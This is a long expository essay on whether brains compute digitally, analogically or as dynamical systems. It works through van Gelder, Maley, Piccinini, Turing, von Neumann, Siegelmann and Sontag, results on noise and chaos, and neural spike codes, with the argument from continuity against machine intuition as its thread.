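Baltieri and colleagues described the governor as if it were an agent that predicts the angle of its own arms and acts to reduce its errors, and this description reproduced the engine's behaviour near its steady speed. They warned that if virtually any system fits such a description, the description may explain little about minds. Putnam's claim that every physical system realises every finite automaton raises the same worry about computational descriptions.

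The governor shows that a task that seems to need calculation may not need any, but calculation can also work. Engineers now control many engines with digital electronics that measure and adjust so often that the delay hardly matters. Van Gelder himself concluded that very different kinds of system can perform the same task, which counts against the claim that discrete machines cannot do what continuous brains do.

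### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder generalized the comparison into the dynamical hypothesis, which he summarized as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems". The first part of the hypothesis is that every kind of thinking people and animals do is the behaviour of a quantitative system in them, at the highest level relevant to explaining that thinking. The second part is that scientists can and should explain thinking with the mathematics of dynamical systems.

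Van Gelder calls a system quantitative if its behaviour depends on distances between its states or between moments in time. If a governor is set to 77 turns a minute, its arms respond more to a speed of 90 than to a speed of 78, because the error is larger. The symbols on a Turing machine's tape differ from one another, but B is no nearer to A than Z is, and the machine's rules depend only on which symbol is there.

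Van Gelder's phrase "highest relevant level" answers the objection that everything is a dynamical system. When a laptop calculates someone's taxes, symbols explain the result at that level, not voltages. Van Gelder claims that in people, by contrast, quantities explain thinking even at the highest relevant level.

One of his examples comes from the neuroscientist Scott Kelso, who asked people to wag both index fingers at the same rate. At low speeds, people can keep the fingers in step or make them alternate. As they speed up, the alternating pattern becomes unstable and the fingers fall into step. When they slow down again, the fingers do not switch back at the speed at which they first switched.

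A single variable describes this well. Let φ be how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, so that φ = 0 when they are in step and φ = π (half a cycle) when they alternate. In its usual form, the equation is

φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the speed of the movement. Both patterns make the right side zero, so neither changes if nothing disturbs it. After a small disturbance, the fingers always return to being in step, but they return to alternating only if b is greater than a/4. Faster movement makes b smaller relative to a, and once it drops below a quarter, only one attractor is left. Here a smooth equation produces two separate patterns and a sudden switch between them, so sharp changes in what people do are not evidence of discrete machinery.

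Van Gelder expected such explanations to spread mainly because thinking happens in real time, in a nervous system, a body and an environment that scientists already describe with equations of this kind. He still presented the hypothesis as an open one that only a long run of successful models could confirm.

Van Gelder's hypothesis gives the argument from continuity less support than it may seem to. He defined dynamical systems by the distances between their states, so a system that moves in small steps can qualify. He limited the claim to people and animals, and took no position on whether digital computers could think. He also accepted that most, if not all, dynamical systems relevant to the study of thinking are computable, so a digital computer can calculate their behavior without being such a system itself.

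*Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that a strictly continuous process cannot exactly carry out a logical instruction such as "if x is greater than 0, do this; otherwise do that", because the instruction requires a jump. A continuous system can come close by changing very steeply around zero, or by settling into one of two attractors, as the fingers do.

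### Objections from Eliasmith and Mitchell

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, asked how the brain is supposed to resemble a governor and considered three answers. The first is that the governor might play the role that the Turing machine plays in the classical theory. But the Turing machine is defined mathematically, so other systems can be proved equivalent to it, whereas the governor is a single physical object and nothing determines which systems are relevantly similar to it. The second is that the governor might be a basic building block, like the units in a connectionist network, but there is no biological reason to think so and van Gelder rejected the idea. The third is that the governor is an illustration. Eliasmith thought its lessons were not new, because connectionists already believed that thinking need not be symbol manipulation and that the brain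 is a dynamical system.

Van Gelder's 1998 definition partly answers this, because it defines a class of systems without mentioning the governor. It does not show that systems as simple as the governor can scale up to human thinking. Eliasmith raised this problem with van Gelder's own example of high-level thinking, a theory of decisions by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. The version van Gelder used describes an animal or person approaching food when hungry and losing interest when full, which is a simple decision. Busemeyer and Townsend also called their theory computational, which makes it an awkward example of an alternative to computation. By 1998 van Gelder accepted that dynamical systems can compute in a broad sense without being digital computers. This removed the contradiction but made his position harder to distinguish from connectionism.

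The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a full account of thinking needs both structure and change. She compared the dispute to one in evolutionary biology, where natural selection explains how organisms change but not which bodily structures can arise. Dynamical models of thinking have a similar gap. Busemeyer and Townsend's later model describes how variables for attention and preference change until a decision is made, but it doesn't explain how a brain attends to something or why a person prefers one thing to another. Symbolic theories have the opposite gap, since they describe the structure of beliefs without explaining how symbols arise in a brain or what drives them to change.

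Mitchell's own research suggests how dynamics and information processing might fit together. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that are each on or off and update at every step based on the states of their neighbours. Mitchell and her colleagues used simulated evolution to find rules by which a whole row could determine whether most of its cells had started on, although each cell responds only to those close by. The best way to explain the row's success is to treat the moving boundaries between regions as signals that carry information. The automaton has dynamics and processes information, yet it is discrete in both state and time. For Mitchell, the important question was therefore how useful structures emerge in systems without central control, not whether a system is analog or digital.

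Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, argued that noise and other physical limits make the brain discrete at the level that explains thinking. He distinguished two ways of being discrete. A system is discrete in time if it holds a constant state through each interval of some fixed length, and discrete in state if it takes only values separated by some fixed step. Both definitions allow a small margin because real switches take time to change.

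Noise limits how finely a brain can use its signals. If a neuron's response to the same sound varies by five spikes a second from one occasion to the next, other neurons cannot reliably distinguish rates that differ by one. But noise makes nearby values harder to tell apart without removing the values between them, so a noisy signal need not have separate states. Even if it did, those states would not necessarily be digits. Eliasmith treated "analog" as meaning "continuous" and "digital" as meaning "discrete", an assumption the philosopher Corey Maley rejects.

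### Maley's analog brain

A representation is analog in Maley's sense if one magnitude represents another and rises or falls with it, either smoothly or in steps, like the hand of a ticking clock. In Maley's example, an electronic analog computer represents the number 29 as 29 volts in one part of the circuit. A digital computer represents it in binary as 11101, using five separate voltages, typically 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts. To add two numbers, the analog computer adds two voltages, while the digital computer works through the digits place by place, as children do on paper.

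*Toward Analog Neural Computation* (Maley, 2017) describes a gear that sits between two toothed racks. If one rack moves a distance a and the other moves b, the centre of the gear moves (a + b)/2, so movements of 4 and 2 move it 3. The mechanism works just as well if the racks can move only in discrete steps, because the distances still stand for numbers. Engineers sometimes preferred sudden changes to smooth ones. *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (Maley, 2018) quotes a textbook that recommends using a relay, a kind of switch, to change a voltage suddenly, because a smooth imitation left a small error that grew with time.

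Maley thinks brains are analog computers in the sense that they represent one magnitude by another. For example, a neuron may fire faster as the elbow bends further or as a sound gets louder. Brains would still be analog in this sense even if firing rates turned out to come in steps.

The definition fits some neurons better than others. Many neurons in the visual system fire most for lines at one angle and less for lines tilted either way, so their firing rate does not rise steadily with the angle. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, each fire at many regularly spaced places, so a cell's rate rises and falls repeatedly as the animal walks in a straight line. Maley nevertheless lists grid cells as a clear example of analog representation. If they are, the relevant magnitude must belong to a group of cells and not to the firing rate of one. The maps in the visual areas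 of the brain fit the definition better, because points further apart in the field of view generally activate places further apart on the map.

The argument from continuity holds only if the brain is continuous, but a brain can be analog in Maley's sense without being continuous. For example, we can number the positions of a gear that moves in clicks, so a digital computer can reproduce its behaviour exactly.

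### A third kind of computation

Piccinini and Bahar (2011), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that the brain is neither digital nor analog. Sonya Bahar is a biophysicist, and the argument rests on what spikes are like:

1. Neural processes are computations in a broad sense.
2. Digital computation processes strings of digits.
3. Analog computation processes continuous signals.
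4. Typical neural signals are trains of spikes, which are graded in their rate but consist of all-or-none events.
5. So typical neural signals are neither strings of digits nor continuous signals.
6. So neural computation is a third kind of computation.

The first step uses "computation" in a broad sense. According to *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, a mechanism computes if its function is to manipulate variables by rules, and if those variables could exist in different physical materials. Digestion does not qualify, because it has to act on particular chemicals. The rate and timing of spikes are variables of the right kind, since a drum or an electrical circuit can also produce pulses at a certain rate. Watt's governor is a borderline case. In *Feedback Control without Information Processing*, Piccinini used it and the float valve in a toilet to ask whether a device can control something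 without processing information.

Maley finds this broad definition somewhat ad hoc, because the brain seems to be the only new thing it includes. He would rather extend the word "computation" to analog computers, which were the main kind of computer before digital ones replaced them. His complaint about the definition's motivation is fair, but a definition designed with the brain in mind can still be correct.

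In a comment on Piccinini's earlier post *Is the Brain Digital or Analog?*, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson objected to the idea that spikes are not digits. He wrote that if spikes are all that matter, then at any moment there either is one or there isn't, and the signal is a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose a neuron fires 4, 11 and 19 milliseconds after some starting point. If we divide the time into 5-millisecond intervals and write 1 for each interval with a spike and 0 for each without, we get 1011. If the intervals start 2 milliseconds later, the same spikes give 1101. In a computer, a shared clock determines where each digit begins. Without something similar in the brain, the string depends on when an observer chooses to start the first interval. A rhythm would solve this problem if it divided time in the same way for the neurons that send spikes and the neurons that receive them.

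Even with a clock, spikes would be a digital code only if the receiving neuron responded to the pattern of filled and empty intervals and to no finer timing. If the neuron responds only to the number of spikes in 20 milliseconds, 1011 and 1101 have the same effect, so they do not function as strings of digits. If it responds to timing more precise than the intervals, the digits leave out some of what affects it.

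The third step depends on a definition that Maley does not accept. If analog signals need not be continuous, a spike train can be analog even though spikes are all-or-none. Piccinini (2021), in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition. Their disagreement about whether the brain is analog is therefore largely about what "analog" means.

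The claim that spike trains are graded in their rate also has critics. In any short period a neuron fires a whole number of times, so a rate measured over 20 milliseconds can go from two spikes to three but not to two and a half. Rates become smoothly graded only when someone averages over a long time, many neurons or many repetitions. The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that such averages are a convenience for experimenters. In *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), he argues that researchers should ask whether rate or timing plays a causal role in neural activity, and calls the rate-based view an "ad hoc methodological postulate" with almost no support. This criticism only partly weakens the third-kind thesis, because if the exact timing of spikes matters instead, the signal is still graded, since the gap between two spikes can have any length. In his 2021 version of the argument, Piccinini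 mentions both rate and timing, and allows that some neural signals may be digital or nearly so.

The last step is the weakest, because a signal that is neither purely digital nor purely continuous could be a mixture of familiar kinds. Maley mentions that older light dimmers send rapid pulses to the bulb, with shorter gaps for brighter light. The pulses are all alike and the gaps are graded, much as in a spike train. Piccinini and Bahar can reply that a dimmer does not compute anything, and that brains need their own mathematical theory because the theories of digital and analog computers do not describe what happens when billions of cells exchange such pulses. That is a good reason to study neural computation separately, but it doesn't show that machines can't do it, and neuroscientists routinely simulate spiking networks on digital computers.

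### Doubts about the whole comparison

Some critics think all these positions rest on too literal a comparison between the brain and a computer. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta treats describing the brain as a computer as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification of something too complicated to understand in full. Neurons are living cells that grow, use energy and change their chemistry. Neuroscientists who describe a circuit as computing something set most of this aside, and their description can be useful without being literally true. On this view the brain is neither really digital nor really analog, and different simplifications may suit different purposes.

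McCulloch and Pitts were similarly cautious about their own networks. Chirimuuta's position is a good corrective to treating a successful model as a complete description, but it does not explain why some simplifications work much better than others. Ignoring friction gives good predictions for a steel ball on ice because there is very little of it. Likewise, if a model that treats spikes as all-or-none predicts what a circuit does, and one that treats them as digits in a string does not, this difference reflects a fact about the brain.

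In his 2026 book *The Brain, in Theory*, Brette goes further and denies that brains compute. He had argued in a 2022 article that a computer of any kind is a machine that can be programmed. Nobody programs the brain, and evolution and learning program it only metaphorically. Piccinini and Maley can accept this without changing their views about neurons, because neither includes programs in the definition of computation.

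Brette's criticism of neural codes is harder to answer. An experimenter may find that a neuron's firing rate rises with the loudness of a sound, but a correlation seen by an outside observer doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses the rate to represent loudness. Maley admits that he assumes such signals are representations, and his account of the brain as an analog computer depends on this assumption. Piccinini replies that neuroscientists can manipulate representations in the laboratory as well as observe them. If artificially changing a signal changes an animal's behavior in the expected way, the signal is more than a correlate, although it can still be hard to tell which feature of the signal had the effect.

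### What depends on the word "computer"

Part of this dispute is about the definition of "computer", which no recording from a neuron could settle. As Maley notes, the word used to mean a person, usually a woman, who solved mathematical problems by following a procedure, and Turing based his machine on this work. The word later covered analog machines, and most people now use it only for digital ones. The brain is a computer if the word means anything that systematically turns inputs into outputs, and so is Watt's governor, but the brain probably isn't one if a computer has to be programmable.

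Other parts of the dispute are about facts, so agreeing on definitions would not settle them. Some of the positions in the table are compatible. For example, Watt's governor is a dynamical system, and it is also analog in Maley's sense if its arms represent the engine's speed.

| Position | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| The brain is a digital computer | Neural signals form strings from a finite set of types, the order matters, and something in the brain fixes where each digit begins. |
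| The brain is a dynamical system (van Gelder) | Even for high-level thinking, the best explanations use quantities and the distances between states. |
| Thinking needs structure and change (Mitchell) | Equations for change leave thinking partly unexplained until researchers also identify the structures that carry information. |
| The brain is an analog computer (Maley) | Neural magnitudes rise or fall steadily with what they represent, and the brain uses them in this way even where they move in steps. |
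| The brain computes in a third way (Piccinini and Bahar) | Replacing spike trains with smooth signals or with strings of digits would lose something that the brain uses. |
| The computer is an idealisation (Chirimuuta) | Different computational models work for different purposes, and no single one turns out to be the true description. |
| The brain does not compute (Brette) | Explanations based on codes and programs keep failing, whichever code researchers try. |

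## Mathematical results on what discrete and continuous machines can compute

The argument from continuity depends on the claim that a discrete machine cannot reproduce what a continuous one does. No brain recording could establish this claim, but mathematicians have worked on it since 1950. Their answer depends on how precise the continuous machine is and whether the reproduction must be exact.

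### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He answered nine objections to the idea that a digital computer could do well at it, including the argument from continuity in the nervous system.

Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the neuron's output. Spikes hardly vary in size, but small differences in graded potentials near the threshold can have this effect. Turing denied that the interrogator in the imitation game could use this difference between brains and discrete-state machines to tell a person from a machine.

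His example was the differential analyser, a continuous machine for solving equations. If someone asks it for the value of π, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly which answer it will give. But the computer can choose at random among nearby values, with probabilities such as these:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

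The average of these answers is 3.1406, while π is about 3.1416. An interrogator who sees only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Repeating the question would not help if the computer's probabilities matched the analyser's.

Turing showed that a digital computer does not have to predict each answer, only to give "the right sort of answer". He made up the probabilities for his example, and he did not show that a digital computer could find the right ones for every continuous machine, let alone for a nervous system.

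Turing knew how sensitive continuous systems can be. He wrote that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines are not sensitive in this way. Turing described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second, so it has three positions. If it stops a degree out of place, it is still effectively in the same position, and the error does not grow. He added that no real machine is strictly discrete, since "everything really moves continuously".

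### Von Neumann on precision

In his unfinished last book, *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann compared the precision of analog and digital machines of the time to work out how much trouble growing errors cause. Electrical analog computers were rarely more precise than one part in 1,000, and the best mechanical ones reached one part in 10,000 to 100,000. A typical digital machine worked with twelve decimal digits. Adding a thirteenth took only about 8 per cent more equipment and time, but engineers had no way to improve an analog machine from one part in 100,000 to one in a million.

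Calculating with twelve digits seems excessive when the data are accurate to only three. Von Neumann considered two ways in which errors build up. In the first, errors are random and partly cancel, so after N operations the total error is only about √N times as large as a single error. At that rate, an error in the twelfth digit would take a billion billion operations to reach the third, and no machine of the 1950s could do more than about ten billion in two days.

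The real danger is that later operations enlarge earlier errors. If each of 425 successive steps enlarges an error by only 5 per cent, the result is

1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 1,000,000,000,

which is exactly the gap between twelve digits and three.

By this reasoning the brain, which has to do complicated calculations, should also work to ten or twelve digits. Von Neumann thought this plainly impossible. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, and he estimated that this gives a precision of two or three digits. If a signal is off by 1 per cent and each step enlarges the error by 5 per cent, the error is as large as the signal after about 95 steps.

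Von Neumann concluded that the brain uses a statistical notation, which carries information in the frequency of pulses rather than the position of each one. Losing one pulse hardly changes the frequency, while losing one digit can turn a number into nonsense. The brain thus trades arithmetic precision for reliability. He also concluded that the brain's calculations must be shallow, with few steps in sequence. The retina, for instance, reorganises the whole visual image with only three synapses in a row. He suspected that the logic and mathematics people write down are a secondary language, built on a quite different one that the nervous system uses.

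The conclusion about shallowness holds only for steps that enlarge errors. Suppose instead that each step halves the error it inherits and adds a new one of 1 per cent. The total then never exceeds 2 per cent, however long the chain is. Systems that settle into attractors work this way, so a brain with low precision could still run through long sequences. But a process that keeps shrinking small differences also loses them, so it comes close to having separate states.

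Von Neumann's estimate counts against the argument from continuity. Three decimal digits give about the same precision as ten binary digits. If a neuron's signal is no more precise than that, a digital machine can record it in ten binary digits about as finely as the rest of the brain could use it. The actual precision of neurons has to be measured.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In theory, a continuous machine with unlimited precision can compute more than any digital computer. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for networks with a fixed number of units that update together in steps. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. The network receives and produces strings of 0s and 1s, but the activity of its internal units can take any value from 0 to 1.

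If the units could only be on or off, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, such a network would be a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, like the turnstile described earlier. Graded units let it compute far more. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that networks whose weights are ordinary fractions can simulate every Turing machine, and that about 1,000 units are enough for a network that can run any program. The activity of a single unit can hold the Turing machine's whole tape in its digits, and it gains digits as the tape gets longer.

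Networks with fractional weights therefore match digital computers. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, then allowed the weights to be any real numbers, including those whose digits no computer program could produce. Given enough time, these networks can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including those no Turing machine can answer, and each needs only one irrational weight to do so.

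The weight already contains the answers. In a simplified decimal version, each digit after the decimal point stores the answer for one string in a list of all possible strings, with 7 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so the weight might be 0.3773… The network multiplies it by 10 to get 3.773… The whole part, 3, gives "no" for the first string, and the network continues with the remainder, 0.773… Because 3 and 7 are far apart, the network never has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the time needed to reach the right digit roughly doubles with each extra symbol in the input.

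If the running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the input (as its square or cube, for example), the networks are weaker but can still solve some problems that Turing machines cannot. They can solve the problems that a digital computer could solve in polynomial time if it were given a suitable hint, of limited size, for each length of input. In Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, the weight stores these hints as circuit diagrams written in base 9.

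Nobody could set a weight like this without knowing infinitely many answers beforehand. Siegelmann and Sontag replied that such values might occur in nature. A resistance or a friction coefficient could have an uncomputable value that nobody can measure but that still affects the system's long-run behavior.

Their own proof limits how much this extra power could matter. They showed that cutting off the weights and activities after a number of binary digits proportional to T does not change the output of a run of T steps. This is because, as von Neumann pointed out, each step can enlarge the error by no more than a fixed factor. If the error grows by 5 per cent per step, it doubles in about 14 steps, so each extra binary digit allows about 14 more steps. Everything a person or a brain does takes a finite time. Some digital machine would give the same outputs over that time, so an observer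 could never tell from the outputs that a network had the extra power.

### What noise takes away

Noise removes the extra power. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered machines that work in steps and whose states stay within a bounded range. Noise shifts the state at every step, and the probability of landing on a given state changes smoothly from one state to the next, except perhaps at a few boundaries. The machine reads its input one symbol at a time, and its yes-or-no answer must be right with a probability above one half by some fixed margin. Maass and Orponen proved that under these conditions the machine can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise is, however long the machine runs, and whatever real numbers it has as weights.

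A finite automaton can determine whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to switch between two states. It cannot determine whether every such string has as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any number it can store. A noiseless continuous machine could store the difference using ever finer fractions. Noise makes fractions that are too close together indistinguishable, so the machine is left with a finite number of usable states.

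The theorem covers networks of noisy spiking neurons. For these, Maass and Orponen divided time into windows of, say, 30 milliseconds, but let the exact spike times vary continuously within each window. They also proved a converse, that for every task a finite automaton can do, some continuous network can do it without mistakes, provided the noise never shifts a value by more than some small amount. Gaussian noise occasionally produces large shifts, and Maass and Sontag later proved that a network with such noise can base its answer only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, so it cannot keep track of whether the number of 1s is even.

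A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, and such machines can have a vast number of states. Turing calculated that the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore does not imply that brains are weaker than computers, but it does rule out one way continuity could have made them stronger, at least for machines that work in steps.

### Differential equations and Turing machines

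Brains do not obviously work in steps, so a result about continuous time is more relevant to them. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised differential analyser, the General Purpose Analog Computer, made of units that add, multiply, integrate and supply constants. Everything it computes is a solution of equations of the form

y′ = p(y),

where y is a list of variables and p consists of polynomials. For example, if y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁, and the variables start at 0 and 1, then y₁ is the sine of the time and y₂ is the cosine. With a few extra variables, equations that contain sines or exponentials can often take this form as well.

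Such a system can also answer yes-or-no questions. The digits of a starting value encode the input string, and the variables then change smoothly. The answer is yes if y₁ rises to 1 and no if it falls to −1.

Mathematicians already knew that this machine can compute the same things as a Turing machine, as long as it may approach its answer gradually. It was harder to compare speeds, because a continuous system can run its own clock faster and faster. Take any system y′ = f(y) and replace it with

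y′ = f(y)z, z′ = z,

where z starts at 1. The new variable z grows exponentially, so after 10 seconds the system has gone through what used to take about 22,000 seconds. With a similar trick, it could finish an endless computation in a finite time.

Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, solved this problem by measuring the length of the curve traced by a system's variables, which does not shrink when the system runs faster. They proved that a Turing machine can solve a problem in polynomial time if and only if a system of polynomial differential equations with rational coefficients can solve it with a curve of polynomial length. The same holds for functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers, when both machines have to approximate the output to a chosen accuracy.

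The result counts against both halves of the argument from continuity. A continuous machine can carry out any logical procedure that a digital one can, and a digital machine can simulate the continuous one as closely as anyone wants, in both cases without a prohibitive loss of speed.

Bournez and colleagues assumed no noise and exact starting values. In *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, Bournez (2024) later argued that precision does for a continuous machine what memory does for a digital one. He found that a digital computer can solve a problem with a polynomial amount of memory if and only if a numerically stable differential equation can solve it with a polynomial number of digits of precision. This fits Maass and Orponen's theorem, because a machine with a fixed level of noise has the equivalent of a fixed amount of memory.

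No general method can decide whether a continuous system that starts at one point will ever reach another. Such a system can imitate a Turing machine, reaching the second point exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether a machine will halt. Blanc (2026) explains in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that the question becomes decidable for systems in which small enough disturbances never change the answer. If disturbances as large as one part in 2^p(n) leave the answer unchanged, where p(n) is a polynomial in the size n of the question, a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide it. In the undecidable cases, the answer depends on infinite precision.

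Solving an equation in discrete steps can still change how the solution behaves. Bournez (2026), in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, gives the example z′ = 1 − 2z, starting from 0. In continuous time, z approaches 1/2 smoothly. With steps of size one, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With steps of size one half, it reaches 1/2 in a single step and stays there. A brain simulation whose steps are too large could similarly show behavior that the continuous equations don't produce.

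Bournez proved that for every Turing machine that always halts, there is a polynomial equation that carries out the same computation in steps of size one, in smaller steps and in continuous time. An observer who reads it at the right moments sees the same sequence of symbols in each case. The equation tolerates small disturbances, but they must be smaller when the computation needs more memory. The theorem shows that a single equation can compute both in steps and in a smooth flow. However, Bournez built these equations for the purpose, so the theorem does not show that an equation found in nature would behave this way.

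### The objection from chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, recalls how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961, when he repeated part of a weather simulation but typed in rounded numbers, and the simulated weather soon took a completely different course. Since digital computers round nearly every number, Highfield asks why anyone assumes they can reproduce a mind.

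His main evidence is *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019), which studies the generalised Bernoulli map, one of the simplest chaotic systems. The map takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant β and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Mathematicians know many of its exact properties, so Boghosian and colleagues could compare these with the results computers produce using floating-point numbers, the standard format with a limited number of digits.

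The failure is easiest to see when β is 2. In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, and the map then drops the digit in front of the point. Starting from 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, the sequence is

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0.

Once the digits run out, the computed value stays at 0 for ever. The true map, started from a typical number, never stops moving and spends equal time in equal parts of the range. In the 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, a starting number above one half reaches 0 after at most 24 steps. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits, which only delays this. Other even values of β also give qualitatively wrong behaviour. For most other values the simulation looks plausible, but its statistics can be significantly wrong.

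This is more serious than Lorenz's problem. His second run gave different but still plausible weather. Here the long-run averages are wrong as well, so a computer that follows this procedure fails even by Turing's standard. Coveney concluded that chaotic behaviour is "richer than any digital computer can capture" (Tufts Now, 2019).

That conclusion goes too far, because the error arises when a program runs out of digits, not from discreteness itself. In the same report, Boghosian blamed the way floating-point numbers represent real numbers and said that even quantum computers would have the problem if they used this format. A digital computer can avoid it by keeping 24 binary digits and, each time it drops one from the front, tossing a coin (or using a random number generator) to add a new one at the end. With fair coin tosses, every statistic of the doubling map comes out right to 24 digits.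 The sequence also follows a true trajectory of the map, for a starting number whose digits are set by the coin tosses.

### Exact copies and typical behaviour

No digital computer or other physical machine can follow a particular chaotic trajectory forever. A digital computer would need infinitely many digits of the starting state. If an analog device copies the starting state of the doubling map to one part in 1,000, the copy's state no longer predicts the original's after about ten steps. If brains are chaotic, a second brain built like the first would also diverge from it, and even a person imitating their own performance from the day before would fail a test that required matching an exact trajectory.

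Intuition does not seem to depend on the brain's exact trajectory. People recognise a friend from one day to the next even though the state of their brain differs in countless small ways. The friend's face still produces the same kind of response. The exact trajectory may affect which of several ideas occurs to someone on a given afternoon, but a machine that cannot predict that idea might still have ideas that are just as good.

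Noise makes typical behaviour easier to calculate. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) describes one-dimensional systems with simple computable rules whose long-run statistics, the proportions of time a system spends in different parts of its range, cannot be calculated by any algorithm. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, proved that these statistics are always computable for a system with a bounded range and even a little random noise. When the system has only one set of such statistics, the calculation also needs very little memory. Noise has this effect because it erases the infinitely fine detail that could encode an uncomputable pattern.

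This supports Turing's claim about the right sort of answer, but only in principle. The memory estimate shows how the memory needed depends on the noise and the desired precision once the system is given, and a brain has billions of variables. Long-run proportions also differ from the response to a particular question. An engineer would still need to find a good enough description of the system, and some critics believe machines must fail at this step.

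Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made this case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamical system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form a computer could run. On their view, learning from examples instead of equations does not help, because a system that keeps changing along with its surroundings provides no representative sample of its behaviour.

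*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller, Simon and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious digital machines into three levels: which outputs a system gives for which inputs, how it produces those outputs, and what it is made of. It also separates objections that such machines are impossible from objections that they are only difficult to build. It places the claim that nobody can approximate the coupling between a system and its environment at the first level, and the claim that analog processing is necessary at the second.

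Campero and colleagues do not take sides, and they write about consciousness, but the distinction applies to intuition too. A machine could produce the right outputs without modelling the brain. To show that machines cannot achieve intuition, Landgrebe and Smith would need to rule out every other method, and they cannot do that by showing that brains are hard to model. They reasonably warn that surroundings change and that a machine may fail in situations unlike those it learned from. But people also learn from limited experience, so machines need to be tested to find out how much worse they do.

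Highfield claims that if consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing the dynamics of a living brain, digital machines may be unable to have it. What Turing said about typed answers does not remove this objection for those who hold that consciousness depends on how a brain works and not only on what it does. The objection does not apply to intuition as a skill, which is judged by its outputs.

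### The cost of precision

Continuous machines may still be more efficient, since an analog circuit needs far fewer parts than a digital one to add two numbers. But if the analog circuit's errors are random, getting one more decimal digit by averaging takes 100 times as many copies of the signal, whereas von Neumann's digital machine needed only about a twelfth more equipment for its thirteenth digit. Analog methods are therefore more efficient for rough work and digital methods for precise work.

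Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, compared analog and digital computation and concluded that a mixture of the two uses resources most efficiently. The best design spreads the information over many wires, each with a moderate level of noise, instead of using one very precise wire. Sarpeshkar thought it likely that the brain computes in this mixed way, and that this is an underrated reason it needs only about 12 watts. The neuron, with its graded inputs and all-or-none output, fits this description fairly well. But he was extrapolating from electronic circuits and did not measure how brains use energy.

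Von Neumann also expected a mixture, for a different reason. A nerve pulse may cause a graded effect, such as a muscle contracting or a gland releasing a chemical, and receptors may then respond to that change with new pulses. A single process in the body can therefore switch between digital and analog several times.

Highfield estimates that the brain uses roughly 20 watts and contrasts this with server farms that draw gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply 50 million brains, but a server farm answers questions from many people at once, so a fair comparison would use energy per answer. If brains used far less energy per answer, that would be a good reason to build partly analog machines. It would not show that digital machines lack intuition, because a judgement that takes more electricity can be just as good.

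## Recordings from single neurons and synapses

Von Neumann had to estimate how precise neurons are. Neuroscientists can now measure this by recording from single cells with fine electrodes or by reconstructing synapses from electron microscope images. But how precise a neuron seems depends on which feature of its spikes the next cell responds to.

### Rate codes and timing codes

Suppose a neuron fires 12, 31, 58 and 93 milliseconds after a sound begins. In a rate code, only the number of spikes in a given period matters to the receiving cell, in this case four in a tenth of a second, or 40 per second. In a timing code, the spikes' arrival times also matter, so the gaps of 19, 27 and 35 milliseconds are part of the signal. A coarser timing code divides the tenth of a second into ten slots and uses only whether each slot contains a spike. The table shows how each code changes if the second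 spike comes 7 milliseconds later.

| Code | Second spike at 31 ms | Second spike at 38 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 40 per second | 40 per second |
| Timing, exact gaps | 19, 27, 35 ms | 26, 20, 35 ms |
| Timing, 10 ms slots | 0101010001 | 0101010001 |

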